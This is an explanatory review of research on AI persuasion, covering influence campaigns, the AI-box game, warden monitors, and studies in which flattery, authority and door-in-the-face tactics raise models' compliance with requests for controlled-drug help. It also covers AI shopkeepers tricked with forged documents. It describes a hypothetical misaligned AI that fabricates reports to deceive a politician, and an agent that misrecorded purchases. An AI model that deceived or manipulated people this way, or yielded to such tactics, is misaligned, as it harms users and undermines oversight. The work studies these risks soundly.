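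The operators of this campaign used the same AI to write comments and articles. Their comments got almost no response, but they placed scores of articles in outlets that already had readers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the articles were longer and took more work. Still, OpenAI found the same pattern across 30 campaigns, which reached further when they got material into real media than when they relied on fake accounts. Campaigns still need an audience when AI writes their material. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that had built an elaborate fake think tank and still reached relatively few people (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

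These ratings measure how far a message spreads, not how many people it persuades. A video campaign that OpenAI (2025) investigated had about 255,000 YouTube views, but view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that AI can improve the quality and increase the quantity of propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

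The known campaigns may also be unusually clumsy. Linvill thinks the Russian operators' use of ChatGPT for their internal reports helped get them caught. A more careful group could run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI would never see the activity. Even when OpenAI finds a campaign, it can miss what the operators do in private. In one case it rated the public posts at the low end of category 2 but said it had insufficient evidence to assess the operators' covert activity, including their attempts to deceive people directly.

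AI deception sometimes comes to light only because one person gets suspicious. Tom's Hardware reported on an automated news site whose bots posed as journalists and emailed real people for quotes. The site was exposed after one recipient found the questions slightly odd and forwarded the email to a researcher. By then, it had published 94 articles.

### Scams, companions and delusions

A fraudster can succeed with a much less persuasive AI than a politician needs. A politician has to win a majority, but a fraud can be profitable even if only one recipient in a thousand believes the message, as long as messages cost almost nothing to send. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who automated the writing of tailored résumés for invented job applicants. This shows that deceivers find AI useful, but not that employers believed AI-written résumés more readily than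 human-written ones.

Counting frauds that involve AI also can't show whether AI caused them to succeed, because the victims might have fallen for a human's message too. Companies that test their staff with harmless phishing emails could measure AI's effect by randomly assigning each person an AI-written or human-written email, then comparing how many people in each group click.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate when people become attached to companion chatbots. Users may confide readily in a companion app, but people who download one may already want someone to confide in. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were lonely. A trial that randomly assigns people to use a companion for several weeks can separate these explanations if the researchers compare the assigned groups. Comparing the participants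 who chose to chat most with those who chose to chat least gives only a correlation, even in a randomised trial.

Individual cases in which someone develops delusions during long chatbot use are even harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 would develop delusions in a given year even without it. That is 10,000 people, many of whom would probably talk to the chatbot about their beliefs. Chat logs can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, which is a good reason to change how it responds, but not whether the person would have recovered sooner without it.

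It would be unethical to run a trial that tried to make people delusional, so the closest causal evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. However, the beliefs in those experiments weakened as soon as people heard a correction, while delusions typically persist after correction.

### How to detect persuasion that nobody notices

A search for AI-written messages will miss any influence that nobody traces to AI. A better test would randomly choose who hears from the AI and then measure everyone's behaviour, whether or not they noticed any influence. For example, an American campaign could randomly choose which voters its chatbot texts, then use public records to compare their turnout with that of the other voters.

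That test would need to be very large. If 1.7% of people replied and the chatbot raised turnout among them by ten percentage points, turnout among everyone it texted would rise by only 0.17 points. The campaign would need about 1.4 million voters in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, so finding no effect in a smaller trial would be only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't work.

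Randomising people after they reply would work much better. The chatbot could encourage half of them to vote and talk to the other half about something neutral. About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in turnout, and the campaign could find them by texting roughly 47,000 voters. If both groups voted at the same rate, AI persuasion would be weak even among people paying attention. If the encouraged group voted more, the chatbot would be persuasive, but the effect would not have shown up in election results because so few people reply.

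A social media company could use its own records to test whether a covert campaign had worked. After finding a hidden network, it could survey users whose feeds had shown them the network's posts largely by chance, and similar users whose feeds had not, without mentioning the posts. If both groups held the same views in a large sample, the campaign was weak. If the exposed users had moved towards its message without suspecting anything, it had persuaded people undetected.

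## Could a far more capable AI persuade almost anyone?

A far more capable AI could probably convince many people of things they can't easily check, but there is no good evidence that it could talk almost anyone into doing something they are determined not to do. It might not need to, since persuading one person with the right access could be enough.

Disagreement on this question is mostly about whether persuasion has a ceiling, a level of influence that no persuader could exceed, however intelligent. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, because an AI that beats champion debaters but leaves about half of its opponents unconvinced could be close to the ceiling or far below it.

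### The AI-box game

The best-known attempt to test the idea used a human in place of the AI. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought developers could safely keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer that could only exchange text with them. He thought a superhuman AI would persuade someone to let it out. When his opponents said they could always refuse, he offered to play the AI himself.

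The other player is the gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI. The two exchange typed messages in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resist in any way, including stepping out of character or refusing to be convinced, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down after the first two games, but says he followed the AI player's restrictions in both.

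He won those two games, and would have owed the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he had lost. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of releasing the AI.

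Some people who expected to hold out in these games gave in, but the results are weak evidence of how many people would. Yudkowsky won three of five games, so even if he had picked his gatekeepers at random, his true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they were volunteers with enough interest in AI to spend an evening on the game. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine it persuading them, though he says the later players seemed merely curious. A security guard with no interest in AI might be much harder or much easier to persuade.

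Nobody outside the games knows what the players said, because the rules forbid either player to reveal it unless both consent. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. The worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might have released the AI to make other people take the danger seriously, for example, which a real guard would have no reason to do. Yudkowsky says he used no special trick, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

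The game also differs from the situation it imitates. A human player is far less capable than the AI he is pretending to be, which makes winning harder for him than it would be for the AI. Other differences make winning easier. A real gatekeeper could walk away and would fear real consequences. The AI player also decides what happens in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that he has supplied one. Yudkowsky's only two losses came when thousands of dollars were at stake. Two are too few to prove anything, but they fit the common-sense view that people refuse more easily when they have something to lose by agreeing.

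### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

One argument that a far more capable AI could persuade almost anyone is that it could know its target extremely well. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that a persuader who could simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation to find the one that worked best. The real person would then hear only that argument, with no failed attempts to put them on guard.

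So far, AI systems have gained little from personal information about their targets, as in the large British study. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave an AI with a hidden goal the results of a personality test and a short knowledge quiz for each person it was trying to influence. Its success rate rose by 20 percentage points in one situation and fell by 19 in another, but neither change was statistically significant. They also found that no single model was a good substitute for people, because its decisions varied too little between runs. A much better simulation of a person may be possible, but nobody knows how much data it would need or whether a person's reactions are predictable enough.

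Another argument starts from the fact that people's preferences are often inconsistent. Suppose that someone prefers a beach holiday to a city break, a city break to a hiking trip, and a hiking trip to a beach holiday. A travel agent could keep charging them a little extra to switch from whichever trip they have booked to one they prefer. An AI with information about where a person's preferences conflict could steer them toward a particular decision by choosing which options to present and in what order.

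This gives a persuader power, but only over choices between things the person already finds attractive. The agent could sell this customer any of the three holidays but couldn't persuade them to go to prison. Most customers would also become suspicious the second time they paid to return to the beach.

An AI could also be more patient than any human persuader. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and argues that an AI could wait for its own. If the target is a single person, that opportunity might come after a bereavement or a quarrel with an employer. But waiting for years also gives the target time to check whether the AI's earlier claims came true, talk to others about it, or move to a job where they are no longer useful to it.

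The most convincing case that AI could become extremely persuasive involves an AI that doesn't seem to be persuading anyone. The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI would be more like a trusted adviser than the salesman people wrongly picture. Its main example is a busy politician whose AI has been right many times. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

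The AI then tells the politician that one of their longtime human advisers is secretly working against them. It fabricates a think-tank report to make the adviser's past suggestions look poor. Angry emails also arrive from voters about an issue the adviser had said to ignore, some of them written by the AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

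The politician in this story is behaving sensibly, because believing the AI has worked well before and checking everything would be slow. The AI therefore doesn't need hypnotic powers. The post's claim is also weaker than those in many discussions of superpersuasion: the AI would convince most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the adviser's disloyalty, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

One objection is that the adviser would deny the lie and a rival AI might point out the forgery. The post answers that people often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them, and gives the example of tobacco executives who went on insisting that smoking was safe. That example is weak, because the executives made money from the claim and most of the public did eventually learn the truth. The post's doubts about rival AIs are more persuasive. A second AI would have to want to expose the first and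 be able to see what it was doing. Even then, a politician who trusted both systems might not know which to believe when they contradicted each other.

The story depends on two strong assumptions, that the AI is trying to deceive people and that it controls much of what the politician reads. A politician who telephoned the think tank, or asked a few of the voters about their emails, could uncover the plot in an afternoon. The danger is greatest where no such independent check exists, or where nobody thinks to make one.

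### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

The best-known statement of the opposite view is from the economist Bryan Caplan. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was confident even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't construct ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

Yudkowsky answers claims like this by saying that failing to think of a convincing argument doesn't show that none exists. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 ten-word sequences, and nobody can have considered more than a tiny fraction of them. But the number of sequences doesn't show that any of them would work, because it would be the same for a goal that words can't achieve, such as making a person grow taller.

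Many parents would risk their lives by running into a burning building if they heard the ten words "The building is on fire and your daughter is inside." They would do so because they already want to protect their child and have reason to believe the speaker. A stranger without children would not react this way. So Caplan is probably right that no string of words has power over people regardless of what they want. But an AI could still manipulate people by making them believe something false about a person or thing they care about, and it would normally have far more than ten words to do it.

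Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that persuading other people has long helped humans to reproduce, whereas proving theorems has not. If evolution has made us very good at persuasion, it should be harder for machines to surpass us at it than at mathematics. Evolution should also have made us good at resisting persuasion, since people who believed every liar would have left fewer descendants.

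The argument is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that humans are near the limit. The commenter already had doubts because of how well language models argue, and AI systems have since beaten professional persuaders in typed conversation. Evolution also worked under constraints that don't apply to a machine. No human could hold a million conversations, remember all of them and learn from each result. However, an AI learning how to win someone's loyalty over several years would have to wait years to find out whether its approach had worked.

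The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made the fullest case that people are hard to fool. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he begins with an argument from the study of animal signals. Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides on average. If listening did animals more harm than good, they would evolve to stop listening, just as cave animals can lose their sight.

Mercier thinks humans evolved to accept more information from others, roughly the opposite of the common idea that gullible ancestors slowly became more sceptical. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans came to accept far more information, and could do so safely because they also became good at checking it. Mercier calls this combination "open vigilance". When people can't check a claim and don't trust its source, they tend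 to keep the opinion they already had. If persuasive AI became common, it might therefore make people more stubborn rather than more gullible.

This account explains a lot, including why propaganda so often fails, but the evolutionary argument is about averages. Suppose someone follows an adviser's recommendations 100 times. Ninety-nine of them gain £10 each, and the last is a lie that costs £900. The person still ends up £90 ahead, so listening was worthwhile on average. But the adviser did serious damage with one well-chosen lie, as the trusted AI in the politician's story would.

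The ways people check what they are told may also work better on human speakers than on machines. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that the training that makes AI systems useful may also give them traits that get past people's vigilance, even when nobody intends to deceive. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. Mercier accepts that the modern world differs from the one in which our minds evolved, but he thinks the harm is smaller than people fear. He compares it to diet, saying that even surrounded by cheap and tempting food, most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they should.

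Mercier's other main argument is that persuasion is limited more by people's attention than by the supply of arguments. Even if an AI wrote the most persuasive book in history, he expects that hardly anyone would read it. The weak effects of AI persuasion in ordinary life support him. But attention is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that people already consult every day. Mercier says that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections. He doubts that anyone could do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. A popular assistant already talks to millions of people individually, although usually about other things.

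The arguments for a low ceiling on persuasion are strongest for short conversations in which a stranger asks for something the listener strongly opposes. They are much weaker when a trusted source makes a false claim that the listener can't check and that would make the request seem reasonable. So an AI that couldn't persuade a guard to betray his employer might still convince him that his employer wanted the door open.

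### How many people would an AI need?

An AI doesn't need to be able to persuade almost anyone if it can choose whom to approach. Suppose it contacts 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of agreeing to help. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 87%. This AI would look weak in an experiment because about 98 out of 100 people would refuse.

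Requiring several people to agree has the opposite effect. If three people must all approve a decision and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the AI succeeds only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

| Chance that each person agrees | At least one of 100 agrees | All three of three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in a billion |
| 2% | 87% | 8 in a million |
| 50% | Almost certain | 12.5% |
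| 90% | Almost certain | 73% |

How an organisation divides authority can therefore matter more than how resistant its members are. But this protection disappears if an AI can try one committee after another. If it had a 12.5% chance of persuading any one committee of three, it would have about a 74% chance of persuading at least one of ten separate committees.

These calculations assume that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's, which is often false. When an AI needs only one helper among many people, dependence between their answers can lower its chance of success. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its approach works on 4% of people and a 50% chance that it works on nobody. The average is still 2%, but the chance of finding at least one helper among 100 people falls from 87% to 49%.

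People can also warn each other. If each person has a 2% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt, the AI has at most about a 29% chance of success, however many people it can approach. A workplace where employees readily report odd requests may be safer than one where they are harder to persuade but don't report them.

The AI usually benefits when committee members tend to give the same answer. Three officials who rely on the same AI-written briefing may all believe the same lie, and two who are convinced may pressure the third. If all three always answer alike, the chance of approval is 50%, compared with 12.5% if they decide independently, and the committee is no safer than one person.

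It also matters whether the members *have to* act together. Yudkowsky suggested several versions of his game with more than one gatekeeper. In one, each gatekeeper can release the AI alone but is allowed to do so only if the others agree, and the AI can talk to each of them secretly. The AI would then need to persuade only one person to break the rules. A real safeguard would have to make release impossible unless every gatekeeper took part.

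Finally, the person who agrees has to be able to do what the AI wants. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies may be easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they have helped to build. One of them could do far more for an AI than a hundred ordinary users. But a chief executive relies on engineers, security staff and a board, some of whom might refuse or ask questions, so the AI might have to persuade them too.

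### Giving people an AI adviser of their own

People may also be harder to manipulate if a second AI, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a "warden", is watching the conversation. The warden reads each message and can send the person a private warning, which the person is free to ignore. It can't block anything or see the first AI's hidden reasoning.

To test the idea, they recruited 120 people online and gave each of them four decisions to make with an AI's help:

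- which of two candidates to hire
- how much access to their files to give a coding assistant
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company board
- which of three simulated funds to invest in

In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI honestly tried to help. In the other two, it had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with a high broker's fee. Half of the experiment's conditions included a warden, and each participant had one in all four conversations or in none. The manipulative AI was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

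People made the choice the manipulative AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced this rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board presentation and 19 for hiring, though the reduction for hiring wasn't statistically significant.

The 65.4% doesn't measure how many people the AI manipulated, because some would have made the same choice without any encouragement. The experiment can't show how many would have, because nobody made the decisions without an AI. The comparison between people with and without a warden is more reliable, but it rests on only 240 manipulative conversations, or about 30 with a warden and 30 without in each situation.

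The warden also made people too suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the decision. When the decision was about file access, the added caution did less harm because people typically offered to share a few specific files instead of refusing altogether.

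Wachowiak and colleagues then ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models also played the people. These covered 14 situations and models from seven families. In the main comparison, the strongest model in each family tried to manipulate the weakest. It succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden's own ability made surprisingly little difference:

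| Warden | Manipulation succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the target | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As strong as the manipulator | 10.8% |

This is encouraging, because people facing a far more capable AI might have only weaker AIs to protect them. It may be easier to notice manipulation from outside a conversation than to resist it from inside. But the target in these conversations was a language model, not a person. Telling the target to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

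A superhuman persuader would be harder to catch. The manipulative AI in these experiments had instructions to influence the target but none to fool the warden, which read every message it sent. A more capable AI could write messages that seemed innocent to both. The experiments also covered only single conversations, whereas the politician's AI earned trust over a long period and then lied. A warden that read only the conversation would see a helpful assistant passing on worrying news. To expose the lie, it would need to investigate the report and the emails independently.

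False alarms could also outweigh the benefits in everyday use. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 conversations are manipulative and the results of the human experiment apply. The warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions in those 100 conversations, but would cause about 850 worse decisions in the other 9,900. The warden would be worth using only if giving in to manipulation did at least 24 times as much harm as wrongly distrusting good advice. That is unlikely to be true for someone choosing a fitness tracker, but quite plausible for someone who controls a company's most sensitive systems and can turn down many honest requests without much harm.

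## Do the tactics that sway people also sway AI systems?

Many of these tactics work on AI systems too. Flattery, claims of authority and small requests that lead to bigger ones can all make AI systems more likely to give help they would otherwise refuse. The effect varies greatly with the model and the wording, and at least one well-known tactic works on some models and backfires on others. Customers have also talked AI shopkeepers into giving away their stock.

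### Seven principles of influence

The main evidence comes from *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which the journal *PNAS* published in May. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making controlled drugs. They are among their companies' smaller and cheaper models, but all three can reason in writing before they answer.

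The experiment tested seven principles from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper. For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times with each of six substances on each model, for 126,000 conversations in total. Another AI rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

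Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | How it works on people | Compliance with control prompt | Compliance with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having agreed to one thing, people try to stay consistent | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | People favour family and members of their own group | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | People copy what others do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
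| Scarcity | People want what is about to run out | 54% | 63% |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | People help those who praise or resemble them | 19% | 26% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The weakness therefore isn't unique to one company's training.

The starting rate of 35.3% partly reflects the study's design. The researchers used a pilot test to choose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes didn't, because persuasion can't have a visible effect where the answer never changes. The results therefore apply to borderline requests, and don't show that flattery would get a model to help with something it always refuses. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the rates also include partial answers. The models therefore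 gave a complete recipe in fewer than 51.3% of the persuasive conversations.

### Why the principles can't be ranked

Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking of the principles, with commitment at the top and liking at the bottom, because each principle's effect depended heavily on how they worded it. Wording mattered even in the control prompts, which used no persuasion principle. Compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion.

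A single change of wording can also have a large effect. In a test of unity described by Knowledge at Wharton, researchers changed only who was supposedly asking Claude Haiku 4.5 about a particular steroid. Compliance rose from 6% to 66%, compared with an average gain from unity of 22 percentage points.

The commitment result is hard to compare with the others for another reason. In that test, the model had already helped with an easier request, while the published example of a control is a single request with nothing before it. The model may have been staying consistent in something like the human sense, or it may just have continued a pattern, since the conversation already contained a helpful answer to a similar question.

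### A smaller effect than a year earlier

The same team had found a much larger effect in a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, either to insult the user or to help make a restricted drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

The increase from persuasion thus fell from 39 points to 16, but the researchers changed the requests and the prompts as well as the models, so the drop may overstate or understate how much more resistant the models became. Getting a chatbot to call someone a jerk is easier than getting help with a controlled drug, so the older study probably made persuasion look more powerful. On the other hand, two of the researchers told Dolan that they had to use subtler tactics on the newer models because compliance fell sharply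 when a model detected a tactic. The cruder prompts of 2025 might therefore have raised compliance by less than 16 points on the newer models.

The similar starting rates, 33% and 35%, also don't show that the two generations were equally cautious, because the researchers chose the later requests to produce middling rates. The newer models are probably harder to persuade, as the researchers believe, but the two studies can't show by how much.

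Another reason not to rank the principles is that the effect of scarcity differed widely between the two studies. In the earlier study, it had one of the largest effects, raising compliance with the request for an insult from 13% to 85%, but in the later one it added nine percentage points.

### Unsafe orders in a hospital

Pressure from authority had a much smaller effect when the models made medical decisions. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models situations in which somebody wanted them to do something unsafe, such as going ahead without a patient's consent. The models chose from four actions, two safe and two unsafe. Some prompts added pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, such as a direct order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility.

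Across about ten million answers, the models chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time without added pressure and 16.0% of the time when a superior gave the order. The increase was consistent but small, and most of the unsafe choices did not depend on added pressure.

A short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe made far more difference, lowering the rate of unsafe choices under orders from a superior to 9.6%. In cases based on real hospital discharge notes, where the models did much worse, the reminder cut the rate from 46.6% to 24.5%. A hospital would still find 24.5% unacceptable, but the comparison suggests that a model's standing instructions can matter more than the rank of the person speaking to it.

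### Asking for too much first

If AI systems had simply absorbed human psychology, every tactic that reliably sways people should also work on them. A good test is the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 experiment with people, 50% agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later research found a smaller but reliable effect.

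*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models in August 2026. The requests were harmless. Each of the 60 questions asked which institution of a certain kind the model thought deserved a particular criticism. The larger request asked the model to rank all institutions of that kind, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

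| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

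The technique worked on four of Anthropic's models and backfired on the fifth and on the most capable OpenAI and Google models in the test. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. All seven of Cialdini's principles had made Claude Haiku 4.5 more compliant in the *PNAS* study.

Jordan also tested what happened when the model had first refused a large request on an unrelated subject. All nine models showed one part of the human pattern. They were more willing to answer after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, although for some the difference was very small. Backing down from a related request therefore seems to help a little. But an earlier refusal made the Opus 5 model more willing to answer the next question, even when the two were unrelated, while it made most of the other models less willing.

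Jordan suggests that models tend to keep to the position they took in their previous reply. A model that has refused to declare a ranking objectively correct can offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to write a set of instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set. This fits Jordan's results on requests from public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique didn't significantly help with any model on these requests, and Opus 5 became 13 points less likely to comply. Changing what was asked for worked far better. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on every attempt.

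Spotting the trick doesn't seem to be why the models resisted. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, though a model could have noticed one without mentioning it. The main limitation is that the nine-model comparison used only one kind of question, which Jordan chose partly because Opus 5 sometimes refused it. The results show that a tactic that sways people can fail or backfire on an AI, but not how often this happens.

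### Did the models learn this from people?

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they offer a plausible explanation. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and go easier on their friends, and a model trained to predict such writing may pick up the same habits. Post-training then rewards answers that human raters find polite and cooperative, which could strengthen those habits.

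Models from three companies all yielded, which supports this explanation because all of them learned from human writing. Two of the researchers also told Dolan that a model was more likely to take an action when told that a survey of people had favoured it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. We would expect this difference if models learned the habit from human writing, since people in that writing hardly ever defer to surveys of AIs.

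Imitation alone can't explain why the door-in-the-face tactic made some models more compliant and others less, since all nine had learned from large amounts of human writing. The companies' post-training methods may explain the difference, but they are mostly secret.

Some of the effect may not be social pressure. A request for technical help is more likely to be legitimate if it seems to come from an expert than from a stranger, and a careful person might take that into account too. Praise and favours reveal nothing about whether a request is safe, and the tactics that use them, liking and reciprocity, had the smallest effects in the *PNAS* study, at seven points each. This explanation fits the results only loosely, because the wording of the prompts affected them so much and because commitment, which had the largest effect, also gives a model little reason to think that a request is safe.

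The *PNAS* experiments used only finished commercial models, so they can't show whether the models learned to yield from human writing or from post-training. A better test would measure how easily one model yields before and after each stage of post-training. If the base model already deferred to experts and friends, the habit would come from human writing. If the habit appeared only after human raters had rewarded cooperative answers, the developers would have taught it by accident and might be able to remove it.

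### When models hold firm

Sycophancy is easiest to see when a model abandons its view because someone disagrees. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied when this happens. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether breaking a promise is acceptable if it prevents serious harm, and recorded each model's answers on a seven-point scale. They then pressured the models to change their answers.

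The models were more easily persuaded of positions close to their own. Arguments typically moved them 30 to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. People show a similar pattern, accepting opinions near their own and rejecting distant ones.

The supposed source of an answer also mattered. When the researchers falsely told GPT-4o that it had previously given a particular answer, it adopted that answer 91% of the time, compared with 44% when they attributed the answer to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Like the commitment result, this suggests that a model's own earlier statements, real or invented, influence it unusually strongly. But the effect was much weaker in newer models, which adopted answers falsely attributed to them between 12 and 42% of the time.

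Wang and Koch also put each model in a group with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. Five of the seven models tested this way kept their original view when two copies opposed them and one agreed. Three of those five were more confident with a single ally than when all three copies agreed with them. When all three copies disagreed, the five models gave up their view in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the other two, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. Similarly, people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s often gave in to a unanimous group but resisted much better with one ally.

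Wang and Koch describe the five as the more capable models, but the other group has only two models, so this is weak evidence about capability. The experiment also can't show whether a model that holds firm is being principled or stubborn, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. A model that discounts views far from its own may also discount a correct one.

### The AI shopkeeper

These experiments test one answer at a time, whereas customers of a shop run by an AI have a reason to look for weaknesses and weeks to find them. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers by text message.

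Anthropic reported that customers soon talked Claudius into bad deals. They got it to hand out numerous discount codes and give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, a heavy and expensive metal. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed the point was excellent, but it didn't reliably learn from such mistakes.

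Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer versions of Claude and changed Claudius's job. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item and collect payment before ordering. It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI, called Seymour Cash, became its manager.

The shop began to make money. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic credits the procedures more than the manager for the improvement. Its staff, who were the shop's customers, had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the change.

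The staff then tried other tricks. While Claudius was running a vote to name the new manager, one employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed this without evidence, and ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected chief executive of the business.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. Nearly 70 of them spent three weeks with two versions of the shopkeeper in late 2025, according to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished. One reporter sent the first version more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then announced a day of free goods. A colleague then got it to stop charging altogether by citing a made-up company rule. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and its losses passed $1,000.

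The second version, which had a newer model and the AI manager, at first refused to cut prices. The reporter who had invented the Soviet history returned with forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's powers. The manager accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful, which led Claudius to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. That would explain the discounts better than it explains the forged minutes, which worked by deception. A human shop assistant might also have believed the minutes, but could have phoned a board member. Anthropic and Andon Labs also told Stern that the long record of messages may have made the AI lose track of its goals, and that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

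The number of customers also matters, just as the number of people matters when an AI is looking for one willing human. If each of 70 customers independently had a 5% chance of persuading the shopkeeper to make everything free, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would succeed.

An AI agent resisted manipulation better in a later test, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. About 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. The comparison with the earlier shops is imperfect, because fewer people were trying to trick Vendo and an illegal purchase is easier to recognise as wrong than a generous discount. Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. It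 lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

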